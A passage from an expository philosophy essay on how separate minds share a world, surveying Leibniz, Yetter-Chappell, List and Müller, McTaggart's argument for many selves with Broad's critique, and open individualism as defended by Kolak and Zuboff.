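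Xuanzang's version fits the weaker form of idealism, in which Ben's mind needs Anna's mind in order to be an object for her, but can exist without it. Li goes further and interprets the mirror as direct experience of another person as "you", which would make inference unnecessary. This may well describe what it is like for Anna to talk to Ben, but she would also experience a convincing hologram as "you", at least until she found out what it was.

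## What would make separate minds share one world?

Suppose Anna and Ben sit on opposite sides of a table with a cup between them. Anna sees its handle, and Ben sees a chip in the rim that she cannot see. The table tilts, and they both watch the cup slide off. Even if we grant that Ben has a mind, we still need to explain why his experiences fit hers. His view of the cup differs from hers as the rules of perspective predict, and the cup starts to fall in both streams of experience at the same moment.

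When two people see a cup, an idealist cannot explain the match between their experiences by a single material cup that both perceive. Berkeley explained such matches by God's plan, and Dharmakīrti explained them by similar conditions in each mind, as when two people with the same eye disorder each see two moons.

Meixner, who draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, distinguishes what an object is in one experience from what it is in all experiences taken together. If Anna misjudges the cup's shape at a glance, further glances can correct her, and the real shape is the one that stays stable as more experiences are included. An idealist can therefore separate appearance from reality without comparing experience to anything outside it. But this works for a shared cup only if different people's experiences already cohere.

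### Leibniz's harmony

Leibniz denied that minds affect one another. In the *Monadology* (1714) he says that monads have no windows through which anything could enter or leave. Each one perceives the whole universe from its own point of view, as people see one town differently from different sides, and each of its perceptions develops out of earlier ones by a law of its own. So when Anna and Ben both see the cup fall, each one's perception comes entirely from that person's own previous states. Their perceptions match because God created minds whose whole histories would fit together.

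In 1696 Leibniz illustrated the idea, as it applies to soul and body, with two clocks that always agree. The clocks might influence each other, a workman might keep adjusting them, or their maker might have built them so well that each keeps time by itself. Leibniz chose the last explanation. Berkeley's God, who causes every sensory idea as it occurs, is more like the workman.

Pierre Bayle, a French philosopher, objected in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697) that he could not see how a mind could produce its own surprises. He asked why a dog's pleasure in its food would suddenly turn into pain when a man hits it with a stick, if nothing outside the dog's soul acts on it. Leibniz replied that the soul already contained faint perceptions of the man and the raised stick, which the dog did not notice. On this view, Anna must have been faintly perceiving whatever was about to tilt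 the table. Bayle later added that a thing without parts, left alone, should keep doing the same thing, as an undisturbed atom would keep moving in a straight line. Leibniz answered that a soul has no parts but has many perceptions at once, each tending towards some change.

These replies make the theory coherent, but only by assuming a great deal. Anna must unconsciously perceive everything in the universe, and without God, the match between her history and Ben's would still be an enormous coincidence.

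The harmony does not itself require Ben to exist. Leibniz wrote in his *New System* (1695) that each soul has its perceptions as if nothing existed but God and itself. When Bayle pressed him on this, he said that the solitary soul was only a fiction he had used to show that a soul's feelings come from within. He believed in many minds because he thought that God creates the best world, and that many points of view on one universe combine the greatest variety with the greatest order. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to believe in Ben, but that reason comes from God's preference for variety and not from the falling cup.

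### Yetter-Chappell's tapestry

Helen Yetter-Chappell argues in *The view from everywhere* (2025) that something outside us must sustain objects and make our perceptions regular, but that it need not be a god. In *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, she starts with a God who perceives everything from every vantage point, then removes God's beliefs, desires, power and love. This leaves a vast collection of sensory experiences, held together by the same relations that structure our own. One relation joins what we see and hear at a moment into one experience, another binds a colour to a shape so that they seem to belong to one object, and others are relations of space and time. She calls the result a phenomenal tapestry and identifies it with the physical world.

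The tapestry contains the look of the handle from Anna's side and the look of the chip from Ben's. It also contains looks that nobody is experiencing. If the cup appears yellow to Anna and would appear purple to someone with inverted colour vision, both colours belong to the cup. Yetter-Chappell avoids saying that the cup is both yellow all over and purple all over by tying each experience to a perspective, so that the cup is yellow from one perspective and purple from another.

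Her account of perception explains how Anna and Ben share this world. If Anna hallucinates a cup, psychophysical laws produce a new experience in her mind. If she sees a real one, the laws instead join an existing piece of the tapestry to her mind, so the yellow she sees is literally part of the cup. Ben's mind overlaps with a different part of the same cup. If the cup falls, that is a single event in the tapestry, and Anna and Ben each perceive part of it.

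But the minds stay separate only if being joined in one consciousness is not transitive. Anna's thoughts are joined to the yellow of the cup, which is joined to everything else in the tapestry, including the part Ben sees. That part is joined to Ben's thoughts, so if the relation were transitive, Anna's thoughts would be joined to Ben's too. Yetter-Chappell therefore denies that it is transitive. Her account of how two people share a world depends on this denial, which she acknowledges is controversial. Luke Roelofs agrees with her, while Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have argued for transitivity.

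Theists object that Yetter-Chappell has removed too much from God. They ask who has all these experiences, and why they are bound together as they are at any given moment, since laws of nature describe only how one state of the world leads to the next. The coordination problem then returns inside the tapestry, because the handle as seen from one side and the chip as seen from the other have to occur together. Yetter-Chappell answers that when we lift one thread of a woven cloth, the adjoining threads come with it, and no separate force has to move each one. She is inclined to say that the experiences have an experiencer, but that it is nothing over and above the experiences themselves.

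Yetter-Chappell's comparison with cloth assumes the weaving that the objector wants explained. Her account of atoms is more helpful. She thinks that atoms are also made of experiences, and that laws connect small-scale experiences to large-scale ones, so a single small-scale change could alter every view of the cup. The original arrangement would remain unexplained, but an atheist who believes in matter doesn't explain its original arrangement either. The idealist's additional problem is the number of experiences and laws she has to posit. Yetter-Chappell considers this profligacy the most pressing objection to her view.

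The tapestry could exist without human minds, so it allows for Ben's mind but doesn't guarantee it. If the laws that join Anna's mind to the cup apply to any brain like hers, then Ben has a mind too, but we have to assume that they do. And if the tapestry has its own experiencer, three subjects are present when the cup falls.

### List's first-personal worlds

Yetter-Chappell puts everyone's perceptions into one world, but List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, gives each subject a separate one. He uses ω for the third-personal world, which consists of all the facts that an all-knowing outside observer could state, and π for a "locus of subjectivity", meaning whatever we must add to ω to settle how things are for one subject. Anna's world is the pair ⟨ω, π⟩ and Ben's is ⟨ω, π′⟩. "The cup falls" states a fact about ω, so it is true in both worlds, while "I see a handle"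 is true in Anna's world and false in Ben's.

List models this on David Lewis's modal realism, which holds that other possible worlds are as real as ours, although only ours is actual. Similarly, Ben's world is as real as Anna's, but only hers is present for her. This is also why she has no direct access to his experiences.

If the same ω appears in both pairs, the cup cannot fall for Anna and stay on the table for Ben. But List has put the same ω in both by stipulation, and we can still ask why the worlds that exist have it in common. He suggests that philosophers who regard the first-personal level as fundamental could start with first-personal worlds and define a third-personal world as a class of them that agree on all third-personal facts. This should appeal to an idealist, who doesn't want a cup that exists apart from experience. But then saying that Anna and Ben share a world would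 mean only that their worlds agree, which is what we wanted to explain. If ω instead exists independently of the first-personal worlds, it can explain the agreement, but so could a material world.

List considers the objection that he has confused consciousness with indexicality, the feature of words like "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them and where. A dot on a phone's map shows Anna where she is without adding a second world to the one on the map. If a locus of subjectivity were only such a dot, Anna and Ben could be at two places in a single world. List agrees that "I am in Munich" need not describe an experience, but replies that consciousness is still indexical, because experiences occur only for someone. He adds that a locus of subjectivity has to be rich enough to settle everything the subject experiences. A dot is not, because two subjects could in principle have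 the same dot and different experiences.

List's theory can accommodate scientific laws about which physical systems are conscious. Such a law specifies which loci can go with a given ω. If the law assigns a locus to every working human brain, and every permitted pair of ω and locus is real, then Ben's having a working brain implies that he has a mind. But List doesn't derive the reality of other people's worlds from anything more basic. He accepts it largely to avoid solipsism.

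*A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List, 2023) makes this choice explicit by arguing that four plausible claims cannot all be true, though any three can be true together. Roughly, the claims are that some facts are irreducibly first-personal, that I am not the only subject, that reality does not break up into incompatible fragments, and that there is only one world. List gives up the last claim in his many-worlds theory. A solipsist can instead give up the second and keep the rest, so the framework allows for other minds without requiring them.

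### Müller's observer states

In *Law without law* (2017), the physicist Markus Müller assumes neither a shared world nor anyone who planned it. He starts with an observer state, which is all the information an observer holds at a moment, including unconscious memory, written as a finite string of 0s and 1s. Observers acquire one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is a 0 or a 1 depends only on the observer's current state and is given by algorithmic probability.

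Suppose we give a universal computer, which can run any program, a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The algorithmic probability of a string is, apart from a technical correction, the total probability of the programs whose output begins with that string. A string of a million zeros has a high probability because a very short program can print it, while a string of a thousand random coin tosses has a low one because a program usually has to list them all. Müller treats these probabilities as real chances, not as anyone's degrees of belief.

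Under this rule, patterns tend to continue. If an observer has seen n bits, all of them 1s, the chance that the next bit is a 0 is on the order of 1/n for most values of n. Müller also proves that for any probabilistic law μ that a computer could calculate, there is a probability of at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> that the observer's chances will converge in the long run on the ones μ gives. Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so the guarantee is strongest for simple laws. From this point on he assumes, but does not prove, that every observer ends up with a law of this kind.

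Anna can then predict her experiences by modelling the process that computes μ. She calls that process the external world, and the cup is part of it.

Ben is another growing string of bits that a simple rule can pick out within Anna's world. The third-person probability, P₃, is the chance, under the laws of Anna's world, that the Ben she sees will acquire certain bits next. The first-person probability, P₁, is the chance that someone in Ben's state really will acquire them, and it is again algorithmic probability. Suppose Anna's world makes it 99% likely that the man across the table will see the cup fall. It does not yet follow that Ben himself has a 99% chance of seeing it.

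Müller proves that the two probabilities come together as Ben's record grows. If z₁…zₙ are the bits Ben has so far and y is a possible continuation, then with P₃-probability one:

P₃(y | z₁…zₙ) − P₁(y | z₁…zₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

The theorem assumes that Ben survives, never forgets and never stops acquiring bits. It holds because a long record produced by a computable process contains enough information to predict how the process will continue, and algorithmic probability uses that information.

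If Ben's record is too simple, P₁ and P₃ can be very different, in which case Müller calls Ben a "probabilistic zombie" for Anna. He expects this when the shortest description of Ben's state is much shorter than a description of the laws of Anna's world together with instructions for finding Ben in it. He argues for this condition informally but doesn't prove it. Suppose the laws and instructions take a thousand bits and Ben's state takes fifty. Processes much simpler than Anna's world could have produced the same state, and they will largely determine what Ben is likely to experience next. Anna may therefore see Ben watch the cup fall when Ben himself probably experiences something else.

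A zombie in the usual philosophical sense behaves like a person but has no experience. If Ben is a zombie in Müller's sense, the Ben whom Anna sees still corresponds to some first-person perspective, but that perspective is a very unlikely continuation of the Ben she knew. An adult with a rich memory should rarely be a zombie of this kind, though someone whose state held very little information might be.

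Even for an adult, the theorem guarantees only that the chances agree. If the cup had an even chance of falling, Anna and Ben would each have about an even chance of seeing it fall. The Ben in Anna's world will report whatever happens there, but the theorem does not guarantee that Ben, from his own point of view, saw the same result. Müller suggests that we might picture several instances of both people following different branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that picture, the Ben who sees the cup stay on the table shares a branch with an Anna who also sees it stay there.

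One objection is that algorithmic probabilities depend on which universal computer we choose, and no choice is the correct one. Müller answers this in an imaginary conversation between physicists. With quantum theory, we came to accept that not every experiment has an outcome fixed in advance, and he thinks we may also have to accept that exact probabilities are not fixed. His theory predicts only what comes out the same for every universal computer. The convergence of P₁ and P₃ does, because it concerns the long run. The boundary between zombies and others is less definite, since changing the computer changes the lengths of the descriptions.

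Müller also concedes that his postulates don't properly handle forgetting, which people do all the time. He expects them to be roughly right for observers who remember a great deal, and leaves a better version to future work. Death raises a related problem. If a meteorite kills Ben in Anna's world, the postulates imply that Ben must still pass into some further state, so her world is no longer a guide to what he experiences. Müller says the present theory cannot predict what that state would be.

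Müller's theory does not require Anna to share her world with anyone. He notes that physics would still make sense if every observer were surrounded by probabilistic zombies, though he calls such a world "truly terrifying". He also considers whether a single mind might be wandering through all the observer states, and asks what that would mean. His theory includes states but has no basic notion of an observer, so it does not always determine how many observers there are. Müller thinks it is meaningless to ask whether a time traveller who meets his older self is one observer or two.

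Müller later called his approach algorithmic idealism, but in *Law without law* he says that consciousness is irrelevant to it and that an observer need not be human. Ben could therefore count as an observer in Anna's world without feeling anything when the cup breaks. An idealist who wants Ben's surprise to be real would have to add that being in a state like his is having an experience.

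## Why does McTaggart hold that reality consists of many selves?

Leibniz, Yetter-Chappell, List and Müller each describe how several minds could share a world, but none shows from the sharing alone that more than one mind exists. J. M. E. McTaggart, who taught philosophy at Trinity College, Cambridge, thought he could prove it. He set out his proof in *The Nature of Existence*, whose first volume appeared in 1921. He died in 1925, and his former pupil C. D. Broad published the second volume two years later. In the *Editor's Preface*, Broad (1927) explains that McTaggart usually wrote five drafts of a book and was partway through the third draft of this volume when he died. Broad doubts that McTaggart would have changed much.

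McTaggart argues for many selves mainly from principles that he thinks we can see to be true by reflection, not from how other people behave. Blanshard (1929), in *Review of J. M. E. McTaggart, The Nature of Existence*, notes that the book's first volume appeals to perception only twice, to settle whether anything exists and whether there is more than one substance. Many British idealists of McTaggart's time believed in a single spiritual whole called the Absolute. He replaced it with what Blanshard calls "a colony of timeless selves".

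### Endless parts and sufficient descriptions

McTaggart calls a thing a substance if it exists, has qualities or relations, and is not itself a quality or a relation. This definition is broad enough to include sneezes, parties and red-haired archdeacons, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John McTaggart Ellis McTaggart*. Any two substances together form another, so the whole universe is also a substance.

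McTaggart holds that every substance has parts, which have parts of their own, and so on without end. The parts must also be unlike the whole. A fruit smoothie with bits of cherry and orange in it has such parts, but a perfectly uniform liquid could be divided forever and yield only smaller amounts of the same stuff. McTaggart argues that a substance must have some content, and that content requires an internal structure. This is not obvious, since a uniform patch of red seems to have its colour as content without having any structure. Philosophers today call things with endless parts "gunky". Many of them think gunky things are possible, but McTaggart needs the much stronger claim that every substance must be gunky.

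McTaggart thinks no two things are exactly alike, so every substance has some description that fits it alone. "The father of Henry VIII" fits one man, but it picks him out by mentioning another particular substance, Henry. McTaggart's other demand is that each substance also have a *sufficient* description, which fits it alone and uses only qualities, as "the tallest oak" does if one oak is taller than all the others. Without one, we would need a description of Henry to complete the description of his father, and if that mentioned somebody else, we might never finish.

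The philosopher Max Black later challenged the idea behind this demand by imagining a universe that contains only two spheres, so alike that whatever is true of one is true of the other. If such a universe is possible, two selves could also be exactly alike, and McTaggart would be wrong to insist on sufficient descriptions.

Suppose, however, that both demands are correct. McTaggart thinks they conflict unless reality has a special structure. If what a thing is like depends on what its parts are like, its description depends on descriptions of its parts, which depend on descriptions of smaller parts. There are no smallest parts, so this series never reaches a description that doesn't depend on others. A critic can object that we pick out the tallest oak without describing its cells. The endless series is a problem only if a description's sufficiency depends on descriptions at the level below,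 and McTaggart's reasons for thinking that it does are hard to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this part of his theory extremely difficult and rather obscure.

### Determining correspondence

McTaggart's solution is to derive the descriptions of smaller parts from those of larger ones. Suppose the universe divides into certain basic parts, which he calls primary parts, and each has a sufficient description of its own. Suppose too that some relation matches the parts inside each primary part with things we have already described. If the relation is of the right kind, the descriptions of the primary parts will determine the descriptions of everything smaller, however far down we go.

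He calls a relation that does this determining correspondence. Suppose B and C are primary parts, and a part of B corresponds to C. The correspondence is determining if, given sufficient descriptions of B and C, "the part of B that corresponds to C" is a sufficient description of that part. The part must then divide in the same way, with one of its own parts corresponding to each part of C.

McTaggart (1901) had looked for a similar structure twenty years earlier in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, where he asks how a whole could be fully present in each of its parts and still be the whole that joins them. A regiment does not meet this condition, because it exists only in the soldiers taken together, and each soldier would still be a distinct man without it. He could think of only one kind of thing that does, a system of conscious individuals. If only A, B and C exist, and each is aware of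 itself, the other two and the unity that joins them, then each has the whole within its awareness. He reached this conclusion by interpreting Hegel's logic, but in *The Nature of Existence* he argues for a similar one from the requirements on substances.

### Two selves who perceive each other

Suppose a universe consists of two selves, B and C, each of whom directly perceives both. McTaggart holds that a self's perceptions are parts of that self, so B has two parts to begin with. He also thinks that when B perceives C, B can perceive C's parts, and that these perceptions are parts of B's perception of C. The first two levels within B are therefore as follows.

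| First level | Its parts, on the second level |
|---|---|
| B's perception of B | B's perception of B's perception of B |
| | B's perception of B's perception of C |
| B's perception of C | B's perception of C's perception of B |
| | B's perception of C's perception of C |

Each perception divides into two more, so B contains two perceptions on the first level, four on the second and eight on the third. Level *n* has 2<sup>n</sup> perceptions, so the tenth level has 1,024. C contains as many as B. In a universe of *k* selves who all perceive one another and themselves, each self would contain *k*<sup>n</sup> perceptions on level *n*.

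Each of these perceptions can be given its own description. Suppose B is the wisest self and C is the most cheerful. "The wisest self's perception of the most cheerful self" then fits only one thing, and so does "the wisest self's perception of the most cheerful self's perception of the wisest self". We can continue forever using only these two descriptions and the relation of perception. But B and C must differ in some way that does not depend on these perceptions. If we could say only that B perceives C and C perceives B, our descriptions would be circular.

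Broad (1938), in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy*, questions the example because it requires one mind to perceive another directly, and he says we have no empirical evidence that this ever happens. Many people would call it impossible, but McTaggart suspects that they are confusing perceiving an experience with having it. B could be directly aware of C's toothache while the toothache remained C's. This distinction shows how direct perception between minds might be possible, but it gives us no reason to think that it occurs. Broad thinks that even proof of telepathy would probably be irrelevant.

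He is also not persuaded that perceptions are parts of the mind that has them, or that a perception of a part can be part of a perception of the whole. McTaggart allows that someone might perceive a whole without perceiving any of its parts. Anna might see a distant wood without seeing a single leaf. So B might perceive C without perceiving C's perceptions, in which case the table would stop at the first level. McTaggart assumes that selves perceive each other in full detail at every level because his theory needs it.

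The example also requires B to perceive B. McTaggart thinks each of us is directly aware of a self, a particular thing with the simple quality of being a person. Some philosophers, following David Hume, say that a self is only a bundle of suitably related experiences, a view Berkeley had considered in his notebooks. McTaggart challenges them to name the relation that makes experiences belong to one self. Broad answers that the relation might be unlike any other, so our failure to find it among the familiar ones proves nothing. He compares "belonging to the same self" with "lying on the same straight line". He concludes that McTaggart has not refuted the bundle theory, and so has not proved that anyone directly perceives such a self.

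Without self-perception, the smallest universe that follows McTaggart's pattern has three selves. If B and C perceived only each other, each would have one perception on every level, and nothing would divide. But if three selves each perceived the other two, each would have two perceptions on the first level and four on the second, as in the table.

### Matter and sense-data

McTaggart considers three candidates for what substances are: matter, spirit and sense-data, which are the patches of colour, sounds and tastes that we seem to perceive directly. He rejects matter because he thinks the parts of a material object determine what the whole is like, rather than the other way round. If we know the size, shape and arrangement of the parts, we know the size and shape of the object. The endless dependence that he was trying to avoid therefore comes back. We could escape it if each level had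 a new sort of quality, with colours distinguishing the parts on one level and tastes those on the next. But matter would then need infinitely many sorts of quality, and we have no reason to think it has more than a few.

Broad replies with an example in which matter has endless parts within parts, and one uniform plan gives each part a sufficient description. He concludes that McTaggart's argument, "whatever it may be", must contain a fallacy. A simple case shows how such a plan could work. Suppose one stick has one red end, and no other stick has any. We can divide it into the half nearer the red end and the half farther from it, then divide each half in the same way. "The nearer half of the farther half of the stick with a red end" describes exactly one piece, and we can describe smaller pieces by adding more "nearer" and "farther" halves. The number of pieces doubles with each division,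 just as the number of perceptions in B doubles at each step.

McTaggart could reply that the stick still gets its size and shape from its pieces, even though we can describe the pieces by starting from the stick. But his problem was to find sufficient descriptions for endless parts, and starting from the stick solves it. If he also demands that nothing about the whole depend on its parts, he has to show that selves meet this stricter condition. They might not, since B's nature seems to depend at least partly on what B perceives.

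Another reason McTaggart doubts matter is that we never perceive it directly. We infer it as the cause of our sensations, and as Blanshard explains, McTaggart rejects the assumption that those causes must resemble their effects. Berkeley had made a similar complaint. But this argument leaves matter possible, though unsupported, and McTaggart wanted to show that it cannot exist.

Sense-data fail his test because qualities such as redness and sweetness seem simple, so a patch of red cannot have the endless variety of parts he requires. Broad considers it much more radical to deny sense-data than to deny matter. Berkeley can at least say that Anna really perceives something brown when she looks at the oak. McTaggart says that she perceives a self, part of a self, or a group of such parts, and mistakes it for something brown.

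The mind has relations to things besides perceiving them, but McTaggart argues that these cannot supply determining correspondence either. For example, if B judges that C is cheerful, the judgement does not have parts that match C's parts. Broad agrees that perception is the only mental relation that could supply it. McTaggart goes on to conclude that all our thinking is really perception, but Broad denies that this follows.

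### Why one self is not enough

Now suppose that B exists alone. The first level contains one perception, B's perception of B, and the second contains only B's perception of that perception. Every further level also contains just one. Dividing something takes at least two parts, so B never divides. A universe with a single self as its only primary part therefore breaks the rule that every substance has parts without end.

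The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart* explains that McTaggart meant to exclude a solipsism in which there is only one person, who may be infinitely divided, and nothing outside that person. For this solipsism to be true, the primary parts of the universe would have to be parts of that one person, and they would have to perceive one another. But the parts of a solipsist's mind, such as the look of the oak, the sound of the wind and a feeling of cold, cannot perceive anything, because only selves perceive. McTaggart concludes that every primary part is a self, and since the universe must have more than one primary part, there must be more than one self.

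This argument does not depend on analogy, elimination or God's honesty, which is an advantage over the arguments of Berkeley and Dharmakīrti. It would also apply if Ben never spoke. But McCarty's point about proofs still holds, because the argument has premises that a committed solipsist will reject. She can say that her experience contains only so much detail, and that she has never noticed endless parts within parts. Bradley argued instead that immediate experience contains no self for the solipsist to be certain of. Broad remarks that McTaggart cannot use this argument, presumably because McTaggart thinks that each of us perceives a self.

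If the proof works, it shows only that at least one other self exists, and that self might not be Ben. In 1901 McTaggart had said that pure thought can tell us what the basic parts of reality must be like, but that only experience can tell us whether we ourselves fit the description. He based belief in other people on the usual analogy with ourselves, which he admitted can mislead us, as when we mistake an ingenious automaton for a living person. So to judge whether the man across the table is a self, Anna still has to rely on the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

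### Can one self contain another?

McTaggart holds that no two selves share a part and that no self is part of another. He regards these claims as truths about selves that we can grasp directly, and he doesn't derive them from anything more basic. One self can still perceive another's experience without the two selves sharing a part. If B perceives C's toothache, the perception is part of B, while the toothache is part of C. McTaggart could likewise say that each of the Hogan twins perceives an experience that only her sister has.

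Broad offers geometrical analogies for both of the possibilities that McTaggart rules out. One might be that two crossing lines share a point, although neither is part of the other. Another might be that a line can be part of a surface and still be a line. Similarly, perhaps two selves could share an experience, or a self could be part of a self of a higher order. The analogies don't show that selves can overlap, but they make it harder to accept McTaggart's denial simply because he finds it evident. Broad does not think that cases of multiple personality help to settle the matter.

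McTaggart uses the claim against the idea that we are all parts of God. He defines God as a being who is personal, supreme and good. If God were everything that exists, God would be a person made up of other persons, and McTaggart holds that no person can be part of another. He had already argued in 1901 that the Absolute is not a self, and that a philosophy which proves our immortality is likely to make God a community rather than a person. He gave the example of a college. "I know that I can say 'I am,'" he writes, and he knows that a college cannot.

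McTaggart argues separately against a God who exists alongside us and created us. Such a God would be more fundamental than other selves, but McTaggart holds that all primary parts are equally fundamental. Creation also requires a difference between cause and effect that he thinks only an order in time could provide, and he denies that time is real. He rejects a God who merely guides the world for similar reasons. He therefore cannot appeal to God to coordinate people's experiences, as Berkeley and Leibniz did. A cosmic idealist who thinks that one mind somehow divides into many will object that McTaggart assumes what he needs to prove when he denies that one self can contain another.

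### How many selves are there?

The argument requires more than one self but sets no upper limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McTaggart allows that there may be finitely or infinitely many. Each self need only perceive some group of selves, not all of them, so the doubling in the example of B and C is only the simplest case.

On McTaggart's view, we cannot find the number of selves by counting people. He thinks that what we take for a stone or a cloud is really a self, part of a self or a group of such parts, so there could be far more selves than human beings and animals. But he also believes that one self appears to live many lives in succession, and he suggests that love at first sight may come from having known someone in an earlier life. A medieval farmer and a modern nurse could then be the same self, even if the nurse remembers nothing of the farm. McTaggart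 does not go as far as the open individualist, but he agrees that two lives with no shared memories can belong to one subject.

### Timelessness, love and error

McTaggart is best known for arguing that time is unreal. He says that an event such as the death of Queen Anne would have to be future, present and past, and that these properties are incompatible. The natural reply is that the event has them at different times, but McTaggart answers that the same problem then arises for those times. Broad finds no contradiction to begin with, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he called the argument "an absolute howler".

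Several parts of McTaggart's system, besides his case against a creator, depend on the claim that time is unreal. He rejects the suggestion that matter might divide endlessly in time because, he says, there is no time for it to divide in. Broad adds that it is hard to believe that experiences are parts of a self unless we have already stopped believing in time. We ordinarily think that Anna has many experiences one after another, not that she consists of them.

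McTaggart thinks that if one self, B, perceived another, C, directly, B would be conscious of a closer union with C than anyone now feels with anybody, and that this consciousness would be love. In his view, love unites the many selves, and he ranks it highest among values. He holds that nobody can literally love themselves, so in the universe of two selves, B loves only C. Broad doubts that the word "love" has any clear meaning when applied to minds without bodies. The proof that there are many selves does not depend on whether Broad is right, since it uses only the claim that selves perceive each other.

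McTaggart still has to explain why Anna seems to see an oak in time rather than a community of loving selves. He says her ordinary experiences are fragments of her basic perceptions. These fragments form a series in which each includes the one before, and she mistakes this order of inclusion for an order in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admits that he does not know exactly how the illusion arises. Broad objects that McTaggart's general principles seem inconsistent with the kind and amount of error that his system requires. The error must also be organized so that different people's misperceptions match. Anna and Ben may both report that the oak has lost a branch because they are misperceiving the same selves, but that does not explain why they misperceive them in matching ways.

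### A proof by elimination

McTaggart argues that matter and sense-data cannot meet the requirements for substances, that selves and their perceptions can, and that we cannot conceive of any other kind of substance. He therefore thinks it reasonable to believe that only spirit exists, though he does not claim to have a positive proof of this.

This argument by elimination works only if McTaggart has listed every candidate and rightly ruled out all but selves. There may be a fourth kind of substance that we cannot imagine, especially if, as McTaggart says, we are wrong about nearly everything we perceive. If Broad's example succeeds, matter also remains a candidate, and a materialist could accept both of McTaggart's requirements without believing in a world of minds. Idealists who reject matter for other reasons can use the argument more easily, but they still need to accept endless parts,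 sufficient descriptions and direct perception between minds.

Blanshard was more sympathetic than Broad. He thought McTaggart had successfully argued for determining correspondence, but added that philosophers would need a long time to assess such an unfamiliar idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer in 2010 defended McTaggart's point that we can seriously doubt whether there are any smallest parts but cannot doubt that there is a whole that includes everything. If things depend on something basic, the whole is therefore a safer candidate than the smallest parts, which may not exist.

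Schaffer uses this reasoning to defend priority monism, the view that the one universe is more basic than any of its parts. An idealist might add that the universe is a mind, which Schaffer does not claim, and so arrive at one basic mind instead of McTaggart's many. McTaggart thought that a single thing without parts would have no features and so would be nothing. This objection does not apply to Schaffer's universe, because it has parts. To stop an idealist from treating that universe as one all-inclusive self, McTaggart has to rely on his claim that no self can contain another.

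## What does open individualism claim, and how is it argued for?

Open individualists hold that there is only one self and that it has every experience, although experiences from different lives never occur together in one stream. Because they believe in only one self, they can agree with McTaggart, who thought it evident that no two selves share a part and that no self contains another.

The streams remain as separate as we ordinarily take them to be. Anna cannot remember Ben's childhood, and she can't tell from her own stream that the same subject has his. Zuboff denies that people could communicate by extra-sensory means just because they share a subject. He adds in *An Introduction to Universalism* that he isn't questioning whether there are many organisms, and denies only that they are different experiencers. The theory doesn't require the kind of mind some cosmic idealists believe in,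 which surveys every life at once, because it allows one subject to have two experiences without having them together.

### Closed, empty and open

The philosopher Daniel Kolak calls the view open individualism in *I Am You* (2004) and contrasts it with two rivals. He defines a border as any real difference or separation between people, such as the gap between Anna's body and Ben's, and a boundary as a border where one person stops and another starts. Everyone agrees that there are borders, but the three views differ on whether any of them are boundaries.

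Closed individualists think that people are as distinct as pebbles. Empty individualists think that the borders between people are more like those between rivers, lakes and oceans, which we draw partly by convention. Kolak counts the Buddha, David Hume and Derek Parfit, a British philosopher of personal identity, as empty individualists. Open individualists think that no border between people makes them separate individuals. *Awareness Monism (9/11)*, a blog post by Edralis that began as part of a master's thesis, lists four assumptions that Kolak uses to compare the views.

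| Assumption | Closed | Empty | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a single thing with an unbroken path through space and time | Accepts | Denies | Denies |
| I survive only if someone in the future is identical to me | Accepts | Denies | Accepts |
| Whether someone is me depends only on that person, not on whether I have rivals | Accepts | Denies | Accepts |
| There are definite boundaries between persons | Accepts | Weakens | Denies |

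Open individualists keep two of the four assumptions and empty individualists keep none intact, so Kolak considers open individualism the more conservative of the two, even though it implies that Anna is Ben. Its conservatism explains why it appeals to people who think the ordinary view has failed but still believe that a real subject lasts through time.

Kolak's claim is about what he calls the subject-in-itself, which Edralis explains by comparing it to a blank screen that can show any picture. He does not mean that the human being called Anna is the human being called Ben. Anna identifies herself as a woman with a particular body and past, and Kolak thinks she is wrong to conclude that she is identical to that woman and could not have been anyone else.

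### Swapping two brains by quarters

Zuboff came to his version of the view through a thought experiment that occurred to him in 1961, when he was in high school. Suppose a scientist has put Anna's brain on the left end of a table and an exact duplicate on the right. Electrodes feed both brains the signals that Anna's would have received from her body, so she seems to be standing in a field as usual. We would normally say that there are two subjects here, with exactly similar experiences. The scientist then does the following:

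1. He exchanges a quarter of the left brain for the matching quarter of the right one, so quickly that it doesn't disturb the activity in either. Anna surely stays on the left, since one quarter of her brain could not take her with it.
2. He exchanges a second quarter. If Anna was wholly on the left after the first exchange, the second only repeats it, so she is still there.
3. He exchanges the third and fourth quarters, and by the same reasoning she never moves.

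All the material that was on the left is now on the right. But if the scientist had picked up the two brains and switched them, we would have said that Anna moved to the right. The two procedures end with the same arrangement of matter and differ only in how they reached it. Zuboff finds it implausible that this difference could determine where Anna is. He concludes that she was never on just one side, and that a single subject had a single experience at both ends of the table from the start.

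A closed individualist can reply that history often matters to identity. If a shipowner replaces a ship's planks one by one, most of us think it remains the same ship, even if someone builds another from the old planks. Zuboff answers that a subject can't be divided into fractions as a ship or a brain can. After two exchanges we can say that half of Anna's original brain is at each end, but it makes no sense to say that half of Anna herself is. If the scientist is about to cause pain on the left, Anna will either feel it or not.

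An empty individualist would reject that premise and say there may be no fact about where Anna is halfway through. The thought experiment is therefore hardest for people who think subjects are indivisible but depend on particular pieces of matter. Berkeley thought subjects were indivisible and independent of matter. He could say that Anna is a spirit and that moving bits of brain doesn't settle where her experiences will come from. An idealist like him can leave the puzzle unsolved without contradiction.

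### The novel and its copies

Zuboff thinks the exchange seems puzzling because we treat an experience like a copy of a novel when it is like the novel itself. In his talks he has cut two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* down the spine and exchanged their first halves. Each copy then contained half of the other, but nobody in the audience had to ask where the novel or Huck had gone. If a fire destroys one copy, the novel still exists as long as another remains.

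Zuboff imagines a country where people miss this distinction because they have only ever seen one copy of each book. A philosopher there has to persuade them that a second copy of a novel would not be a second novel. Zuboff thinks we are in a similar position with our experiences. In his view, if a meteorite killed Anna halfway through a sentence, and someone in a distant part of the universe was having exactly her experience and finished the sentence, then Anna would finish it.

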